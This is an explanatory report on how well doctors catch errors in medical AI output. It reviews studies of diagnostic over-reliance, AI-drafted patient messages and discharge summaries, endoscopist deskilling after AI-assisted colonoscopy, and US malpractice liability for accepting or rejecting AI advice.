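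The researchers measured over-reliance by comparing consultations in which the assistant's wrong diagnosis was displayed with those in which it was hidden. Doctors put the wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when it was displayed. They still did so in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden, presumably because the same symptoms misled them too. Only the difference between these rates can be due to the display. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so chance could explain it.

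The paper does not directly report how often doctors were right when the assistant was wrong, but this can be worked out from the counts if every correct first diagnosis counted as agreement whenever the assistant was also correct. On that assumption, doctors' first diagnosis was right in six of the 51 consultations in which they saw a wrong suggestion, compared with 14 of the 47 in which the wrong suggestion was hidden.

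The quarter of doctors who did worst without the assistant gained the most from it, about 35 points in accuracy, while accuracy among the best doctors did not clearly change. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about eight points worse with the assistant. These comparisons are exploratory, and some of the pattern would appear by chance because the researchers judged both doctors' ability and case difficulty by results without the assistant. However, a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, similarly found that the models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased responses greatly reduced the benefit. The doctors who benefit most from the advice may also be the least able to recognise when it is wrong.

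### Gains and losses in the same experiment

A study of skin disease allows a more exact comparison, because each doctor answered before and after seeing the AI's answer. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages to support its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own. The researchers did not plant CORA's errors, and they had not told participants that some of its answers would be wrong.

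Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice. They switched to the correct answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their correct answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues regard this as a sign that doctors used the advice selectively, since doctors who deferred blindly would have kept almost none of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

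The result looks less reassuring when measured as the share of CORA's errors that doctors caught. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Doctors were right in 48 of those before they saw its answer and in 31 afterwards. No doctor changed a wrong answer to the right one in these 92 decisions. The table compares these figures with those from Madrid, where the two conditions involved different consultations and the figures for wrong advice depend on the assumption above.

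| Study | AI right: doctors correct without it | AI right: with it | AI wrong: doctors correct without it | AI wrong: with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 73% | 90% | 52% | 34% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 64% | 82% | 30% | 12% |

In both studies, correct advice raised doctors' accuracy by 16 to 18 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 18. Doctors were more accurate overall with the AI because it was right more often than wrong, in 88% of decisions in the first study and 62% of consultations in the second.

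The columns without AI show that doctors working alone did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong, presumably because a case that misleads a model is often difficult for people too. A hospital therefore can't estimate the catch rate from its doctors' usual accuracy. Trials with planted errors may miss this effect, since researchers can insert an error into a case that doctors would normally find easy.

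In the dermatology study, doctors kept their own right answer in only eight of 23 cases when they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in 23 of 25 when they saw no support. A cited passage can be about the right disease without establishing the answer. The numbers are small, and some doctors may have read support into a passage because CORA's answer had already persuaded them. Still, the finding raises doubts about the American rule that exempts some software from device regulation if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

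### Doctors who ignored good advice

Kidney specialists in another trial were hardly misled. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, three-quarters of them nephrologists, tried to diagnose difficult written cases. One group worked alone and had the right diagnosis among its top three in 37.2% of cases. The other group answered, saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5, and could then revise. Its final top three included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases.

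Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a participant saw a wrong suggestion. But GPT-5 probably didn't give a wrong suggestion in all 69 cases. The AI group began with 25.4% of its answers right, so if it gave about half of the trial's 556 answers, the 69 are roughly all of its initially right answers, and GPT-5 would have agreed with many of them. Even if GPT-5 was wrong in only a quarter of the 69 cases, participants abandoned about 6% of the right answers it contradicted, compared with 35% in the dermatology study.

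The participants' caution also led them to reject good advice. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they switched to its answer in 85 of 178 cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. If these had been real patients, far more would have suffered because doctors rejected good advice than because they accepted bad advice. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that doctors' ability to recognise a correct suggestion may limit results more than the model's accuracy does.

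Their starting accuracy was also oddly low, 12 points below that of the group working alone, although the researchers had assigned participants to the groups at random. Participants who knew a suggestion was coming may have put less effort into their first answer. If so, some of the 85 corrections fixed mistakes they would not have made without AI.

Expertise in the subject probably explains some of doctors' resistance to wrong advice. In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, which used an image model, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120 (10%), pathologists lost a correct diagnosis by adopting the AI's error. This count excludes errors they accepted on slides they would have misread anyway.

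### From written cases to patients

All these trials used written, simulated or archived cases. A written case gives the doctor the relevant facts in a few paragraphs. In practice, a patient may forget to mention a symptom, and the doctor may be interrupted while making a decision. But the doctor can also order a test or see the patient again the next week, which often corrects a wrong first diagnosis.

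The models are also out of date. The Pakistani team's first two trials and the Madrid assistant used GPT-4o, and the dermatology study used Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so doctors should now get wrong advice in a smaller share of cases. But they may not catch more of the remaining errors, since those would tend to occur in harder cases.

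Two studies have tested language models in clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, where 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, saw 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had help from a language model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Reviewers found no sign that the model had caused serious harm. These results are reassuring about the model's overall effect. But treatment failures were rare, and most patients would have recovered whatever the model advised, so the trial could have missed many model errors that clinical officers accepted.

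The second study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician at the clinic then assessed and treated the same patient.

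The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients and reported high satisfaction with the advice, but they were only slightly more likely to follow recommendations that matched the physician's decisions than recommendations that did not. On average, their plans moved no closer to the physician's. A physician's decision is not always right, and doctors might have been more selective than these health workers. Still, the health workers' satisfaction with the advice did not show that they could tell which recommendations to follow.

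## Doctors checking text drafted by AI

Doctors can ignore a language model's diagnosis if they disagree with it, but they send drafted messages and discharge summaries under their own names. Any error they leave in becomes something they have told a patient or a colleague. In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues measured how often doctors leave errors in drafted messages.

### Four faulty replies out of eighteen

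PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study of 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each saw 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal, with AI-drafted replies that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. The two factual errors were a typo in a drug's name and outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. The other two drafts overlooked emergencies. One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other offered general information about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

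epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that each of four faulty drafts got past 13 to 15 of 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that took an edit as a sign of careful checking would have been wrong about these physicians.

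In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 80% said the drafts reduced mental effort and 75% considered them safe to use. Most of the physicians had just sent two or more faulty replies, so their trust is weak evidence that the drafts were reliable.

Every physician worked with drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the child's ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies. As with the radiology experiments, physicians in a clinic could catch errors more or less often than they did in the study. Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing many correct drafts made the physicians less vigilant.

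### Drafted messages in real inboxes

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. Better prompts had raised the figure from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that use was similarly low in other pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

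Low use is partly reassuring, because an error in an unsent draft cannot hurt a patient. Multiplying the number of drafts by the two-thirds that Biro's physicians missed would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. However, clinicians presumably choose the drafts that look right, and the reply about stomach viruses looked right to 15 of 20 physicians.

### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

Discharge summaries are harder to check than messages because they condense days of notes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that drafts the central part of the summary, an account of what happened to the patient in hospital. The tool is part of Epic's record system and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers used records from 100 past admissions to NYU Langone Health in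 New York, so the drafts did not affect anyone's care.

Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) spent ten minutes reading each patient's record. They then had three minutes to improve each summary, without being told whether the AI or the patient's own clinicians had written it. Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for hospital patients, compared the edited versions.

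The residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. The attending physicians judged that the clinicians' version had fewer false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons, and that the AI's version did in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences in the clinicians' favour were slight, and the attending physicians attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

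The detailed counts suggest that residents edited the AI's summaries less because those summaries needed fewer additions, rather than because the polished text had made the residents careless. Residents deleted about as many characters from the AI's summaries as from the clinicians' (396 and 422 on average), but added far fewer (197 and 359). The AI's summaries already covered more of the patient's stay, and the attending physicians rated them more complete even after editing.

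Small and colleagues describe the errors left in the edited drafts as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. They accept that the three-minute limit may have inflated the number. The attending physicians saw only the edited versions, so the study does not show what share of the original errors the residents caught.

NYU Langone has since linked every fact in an AI summary to the note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A doctor who doubts a statement can now check it in seconds. The links do not help with facts the summary leaves out, because there is no statement to click on.

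### Live use at Stanford

Stanford tried a similar tool on patients who were still in hospital. *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract, describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each patient's signed notes at midnight and drafted a summary, which the responsible physician received by email. Over ten weeks in 2025, the tool drafted summaries for 384 discharges by 11 physicians. The physicians edited and used 219 (57%) of these in the final document. *JAMA Network Open* published the full study in May 2026.

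The physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented statements in only 2%, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. They thought most of the summaries would have been harmless even unedited, and they reported no severe harm. They initially judged one summary likely to cause moderate harm. It omitted that the patient had already finished nine days of antibiotics for an infection, and that the antibiotic tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition (Stanford, 2026). Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

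This is better evidence than a simulation, since the physicians knew the patients and had to take responsibility for the summaries. But the error rates include only the errors those physicians noticed. If a physician forgot about an abnormal scan and the summary omitted it too, the summary was counted as complete. The true share of summaries with omissions is therefore probably above 25%, unless the physicians mainly sent feedback on summaries that had annoyed them.

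### Errors that doctors catch and errors they miss

A trial in a children's emergency department counted errors before and after review. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main results of the study, which was posted on the medRxiv preprint server in October 2026. The trial randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from the usual templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

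Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 additions (82%) that the model had made without support from the child's record. They corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations (27%) that the model had expanded wrongly. The numbers are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

A likely reason is that an invented finding surprises a doctor who has just examined the child, while a wrong expansion of an abbreviation appears where the doctor expects a medical term. MS, for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A doctor who knows which one the patient has may read the sentence for its general sense and not notice that it names the other. The family doctor who receives the document doesn't know which is right and may believe what it says.

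Clinicians caught 24 of the 44 errors overall, or 55%, but that rate describes neither kind of error well. It could also fall if the model improved. Suppose a newer version made half as many unsupported additions but just as many wrong expansions, and clinicians caught the same share of each. They would then catch 15 of 33 errors, or 45%. The rate would fall even though the clinicians were as careful as before, because a larger share of the errors would be wrong expansions, which are harder to see.

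Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) but left in 16 of the 22 wrong expansions, so a high edit rate does not show that review was diligent. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the original drafts with the signed documents to find the errors that persist.

Doctors missed errors in the trial, but reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. Families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the conventional ones. The trial included only 58 AI-assisted documents, so it could easily have missed a rare serious error.

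### Why reading the draft is not enough

A language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, which removes some of the clues that usually alert a reader to a mistake. When a tired doctor writes a confused note, the confusion often shows, and a colleague knows to ask about it. William Small, who led the NYU study, told Becker's that users need to know AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct".

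Omissions are even harder to catch, because no sentence on the page is wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), GPT-4 summarized 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. It left out clinically relevant information in 47% of the summaries, invented something in 42% and made other inaccurate statements in 10%. Most omissions were from the patient's account of the problem and the findings of the physical examination. Few of the errors were dangerous. They averaged 0.57 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones should do better, but at Stanford omissions were still the most common fault physicians reported.

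To find an omission, a doctor has to remember the missing fact or look for it in the record. In Biro's simulation, the evidence was in the patient's own message, and 15 of 20 physicians still accepted a reply that did not address it. A discharge summary may draw on dozens of notes by different people. Checking it thoroughly means deciding again what belongs in it, which is most of the work of writing one.

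Careful checking can use up the time the tool saves. Suppose a doctor normally takes six minutes to go through the record and four to write the summary. With an AI draft, the doctor might read and correct the text in three minutes. If they also go through the record, the total is nine minutes, which saves only one. Skipping the record saves seven, but the doctor will then catch an omission only if they happen to remember the missing information.

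Stanford's physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but logs from the record system showed a saving of three minutes at most. The researchers' explanation is that revising felt like less effort than writing from scratch. That relief also matters, and epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the summaries may ease burnout. The small saving may be a good sign, since a much larger one might mean the physicians had stopped opening the record.

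Drafts can also add work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of an online patient portal, in which errors and unnecessary details in the drafts could give physicians more editing to do. In the New York inboxes, the model drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so clinicians who saw those drafts had more to read with no benefit.

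### Notes written from recorded visits

Ambient scribes are programs that record a consultation and draft the doctor's note from it. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, a 2026 study, found that clinicians changed a lot in these notes, and that the changes fell into five recurring themes. Many changes were to layout, such as turning long paragraphs into lists or moving a past operation to the surgical history section. Clinicians also deleted boilerplate and passages about medication that were irrelevant to their specialty.

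Other changes could affect treatment. Clinicians frequently corrected names, drug doses and details of tests and procedures, and the researchers think some of these corrections may have fixed inaccurate or invented content. So clinicians do catch factual errors in these notes, including small ones, but a study of edits, like a count of overrides, cannot show the errors that clinicians left uncorrected.

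An AI scribe's note is easier to check than a hospital summary in one respect, because the doctor checking it was in the room. Immediately after the visit, that doctor can recognise an omission better than anyone else, but by the evening, after 20 more patients, their memory may be much less reliable. The recording is the only complete record of what the patient said. If the clinic deletes it, an auditor cannot later establish whether the note left out an allergy or the patient never mentioned it.

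### How good are doctors' own notes?

Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, so a fair judgement of AI drafts has to measure them against what doctors write. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries by doctors and by AI for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Reviewers considered them similar in quality and liked them equally. The AI's summaries were more likely to contain errors, though these had little potential for harm.

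A Dutch hospital found AI summaries about as correct as physicians' but less complete. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs without knowing who had written which. Two clinicians reviewed each summary, and both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. The poisoning records described earlier also had about twice as many omissions when a model wrote them. At NYU Langone, however, the AI's version was more complete. Whether a model leaves out more than a doctor therefore seems to depend on the tool and on how thorough the hospital's doctors are.

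To assess clinician review, it is more useful to compare documents that doctors write alone with AI drafts that doctors have edited. Two experiments included both, along with the unedited drafts. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned doctors in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital to write documents for six invented patients with or without AI drafts, and 17 finished. In South Korea, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 test cases, first without and then with a drafting tool. The urgent care journal JUCM reports the Korean scores.

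| Average rating | Doctor alone | Unedited AI draft | AI draft edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto: discharge summaries, overall quality (out of 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Kyoto: referral letters, overall quality (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| South Korea: discharge notes, completeness (out of 5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |

In the Kyoto study, specialists rated the unedited drafts lowest and the drafts that doctors had edited highest. This is the most favourable evidence for clinician review of drafted text, although the main analysis showed a clear advantage only for referral letters. The department had helped develop the tool, and only one specialist rated each case. The ratings also covered language and conciseness, so a doctor could raise a score without finding a factual error. The drafts didn't clearly save time. Doctors using them finished summaries about a minute faster and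 referral letters about a minute slower, and chance could explain both differences.

The Korean physicians also wrote better notes with the tool than without it, and the edited notes scored higher for correctness than those they wrote alone (4.38 versus 4.20). But their editing made the drafts slightly less complete, so review can create omissions.

The most striking comparison in favour of AI comes from Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. Twelve doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays, half written by GPT-4o-mini and half by clinicians, without knowing which were which. They approved 92% of the AI's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. The 70% shows how poor ordinary summaries can be. The 92% is harder to interpret, because it assumes that doctors notice errors in the text they approve. In Biro's study, seven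 to nine of the 20 physicians approved each faulty reply without changing a word.

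## Endoscopists working without AI after using it

To catch an AI's errors, clinicians have to be able to do some of its work. A radiologist has to find a cancer unaided if the software missed it, and a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis has usually thought of a better one. Clinicians who get less practice at these tasks because software does them may become worse at spotting its mistakes, a loss of skill often called deskilling.

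A decline in a doctor's own ability to find growths would be hard to notice while the software worked. Suppose the software marks 90 of every 100 growths in patients' bowels and the doctor finds 70% of the other ten, so together they find 97. If the doctor's own detection rate falls to 50%, together they still find 95. The total barely changes, but the number missed rises from three to five. Without the software, the doctor would find 50 of the 100 growths instead of 70.

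### Four Polish centres before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspected growths on the video. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment automatically switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those from the AI-free days of the following three months. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures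 after the change, when endoscopists were still getting used to the software.

Before they started using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

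Each extra percentage point of adenoma detection is associated with about 3% fewer cancers appearing after a colonoscopy, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026). If that relationship held here, a lasting six-point fall in detection would mean about a fifth more such cancers. But the Polish endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so they may mainly have missed smaller growths.

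### What else changed that winter

The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. On 1 January 2022, within weeks of the centres introducing AI, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

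Hurried endoscopists might find fewer adenomas, and the researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking. But the study counted only diagnostic procedures, and the extra patients partly replaced screening patients, so the total workload may have grown much less than these figures suggest.

A change in the patients is a more serious possibility, and the results from the AI days fit it. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised adenoma detection by about a fifth. If the patients and endoscopists had not changed, it should have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate on AI days was only 25.3%. If the new patients instead had fewer adenomas, and endoscopists as skilled as before would have found them in 22.4% of patients, the device's usual effect would give a rate of about 27%, close to the actual 25.3%.

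Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the same numbers, that trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing AI with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered from using it. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

In reply to the objection about patients, the researchers point out that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and that the fall remained after they adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older. They also argue that such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than using AI. However, they could adjust only for what the centres recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

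Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that a fall in several centres and among most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the national suspension of screening could also have caused a widespread fall.

The fall was also uneven. The two centres with the highest initial rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, dropped by 8.4 and 12.1 points, more than the other two. Their endoscopists may have had the most skill to lose. The researchers acknowledge that these centres may instead have had an unusually good three months and then returned to their usual rates.

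Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice, so a loss of skill among experienced endoscopists would be worrying, but it would not show what happens to beginners. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". In a December 2025 reply to letters, the researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

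In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" as a better description than "deskilling". They suggest that endoscopists with AI might scan each frame less closely and spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but clinicians need those same skills to catch the AI's errors.

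### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. In this trial, thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial measured how often endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The Polish study used a different measure, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

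| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for who did the procedures, detection in the last phase was almost the same as before AI. The unadjusted figure of 36.3% was higher mainly because the less experienced doctors who already found the most polyps did most of the procedures in that phase.

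The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The confidence interval for experienced Norwegian endoscopists includes a fall in detection of about five points. AI had made no clear difference to their detection while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Loss of skill might therefore fade once endoscopists stop using AI.

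*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese study, makes that explanation less convincing. It followed endoscopists at one hospital for three years after the hospital installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. These endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed seemed to improve. But ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

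An Oxford letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a different result in the Japanese data. Endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in procedures without AI than in those with it, including more than twice the rate of cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. The researchers matched the patients in the two groups but did not assign them at random, so this needs confirmation. If it is right, a hospital that tracked only the adenoma detection rate could miss a more dangerous problem than deskilling.

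### Skills that trainees may never acquire

An experienced doctor who loses a skill might recover it with practice, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never develop it. Natali and colleagues (2025) call the trainees' problem "upskilling inhibition", and BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) calls it "never-skilling".

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) argues that an experienced surgeon can test a recommendation against years of cases, while a trainee may use the recommendation as the standard. This difference matters for catching errors, because a resident who always sees the AI's fracture classification first could become good at confirming classifications without learning to make them independently.

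AI's effect on trainees' skills is also harder to measure. Researchers can compare experienced doctors' performance with their own past results, but trainees have no earlier level of skill to compare against. A proper test would assign some trainees to learn with AI and others without it, then have both groups work unaided.

Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials covering 3,158 patients of trainees and other less experienced endoscopists. AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 6.9 percentage points while it was on, but had no clear effect on the detection of advanced adenomas. None of the trials tested the endoscopists afterwards with the AI off.

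The Norwegian trial tested less experienced doctors after they had used AI, but it had no comparison group that learned without AI. In the last phase, about 17 months after the first, their unaided detection had not improved. They might have learned more without AI or had little left to learn. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

A randomised trial outside medicine shows how good performance can hide poor learning. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic set 52 software engineers a coding task and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in the code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work.

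AI can also teach. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), trainees practised stitching a kidney wound in a laboratory model while AI showed them the path an expert would follow. They outperformed a control group in three sessions without guidance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with software scored an average of 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

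These studies are small, but how trainees use the AI may explain the difference. A trainee who follows a displayed path still makes every stitch, while an endoscopist who waits for the software to mark a growth gets little practice at searching.

### Measures to preserve skill

Lenharo reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Hospitals have started to respond. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. But Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

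Scheduled work without AI is a popular proposal. van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for practising doctors, and a letter published alongside theirs recommends it for trainees. Endoscopists in both the Polish and Japanese studies regularly worked without AI, so the studies are an unplanned test of the proposal. Unaided detection still fell in Poland, where 47% of the procedures counted after AI was introduced were done without it, but it did not fall in Japan. Neither study had a group that used AI all the time, so regular practice may have prevented a larger loss. But if the Polish fall was real, working without AI for nearly half of all procedures was not enough to prevent it.

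Others want clinicians to form their own judgement before they see the AI's. In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* (2026), Youngjin Cho, a medical educator in Georgia, advises students to use their brains first and check AI second. Another teacher has students solve problems with their laptops closed. BMJ argues that a clinician's judgement starts to form during the first attempt.

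Experiments have tested whether this order helps catch errors, but apparently not whether it preserves skill. In the Milan experiment, answering first did little to protect radiologists from wrong advice. Participants in the nephrology trial may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew a suggestion would follow. Clinicians who treat the first answer as a formality may get little practice from it.

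Training programmes could instead delay AI until trainees have shown they can manage without it. *Training future endoscopists* (2026) suggests setting clear benchmarks for unaided polyp detection, then introducing the software gradually. This would at least provide a baseline for measuring any later loss of skill.

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to detect such a loss by auditing performance with and without AI separately. Sánchez also proposes audits of unaided competence but notes that they still need testing. Such audits could work for a large department, but not for one doctor. With 100 unaided colonoscopies in each period, the standard deviation of the difference between two detection rates is about six points, as large as the fall in Poland. An endoscopist would need about 420 in each period for a fall of that size to reach two standard deviations.

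A test with known answers would need far fewer cases. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, notes in the AAMC article that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. He suggests that AI tools could periodically test their users. For example, a colonoscopy program could show an endoscopist recordings with its marks hidden and count how many growths the endoscopist finds.

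Not every skill is worth this effort. Wachter can no longer read a map and doesn't mind. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth, makes a similar argument in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*. He once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic techniques would not be able to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Some 15 to 20 years later, they can deal with many complications without opening it.

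Keyhole surgery became safer without the old skill because surgeons found other ways to handle its complications. The usual plan for handling medical AI's errors is still for a clinician to notice them. Hospitals could let endoscopists lose the ability to find growths without AI if something else caught the ones the software missed, but until then they need endoscopists who can find them.

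## Liability for a failure that nobody caught

A patient injured by an AI system's error that nobody caught may sue. American courts then decide whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer has to pay. They mostly apply rules that predate medical AI and differ somewhat between states.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

To win a malpractice case, a patient has to show that a clinician's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional in the same field, and that this caused an injury. A bad result alone is not enough, so a doctor is not automatically negligent for accepting a wrong AI output or rejecting a correct one.

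In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, W. Nicholson Price of the University of Michigan Law School and two colleagues analyzed the combinations. The table summarizes the four in which the patient is harmed.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, wrong for this patient | Accepts | No, because the care was standard |
| Unusual treatment, wrong for this patient | Accepts | Yes |
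| Standard treatment, right for this patient | Rejects | Yes |
| Unusual treatment, right for this patient | Rejects | No, because the care was standard |

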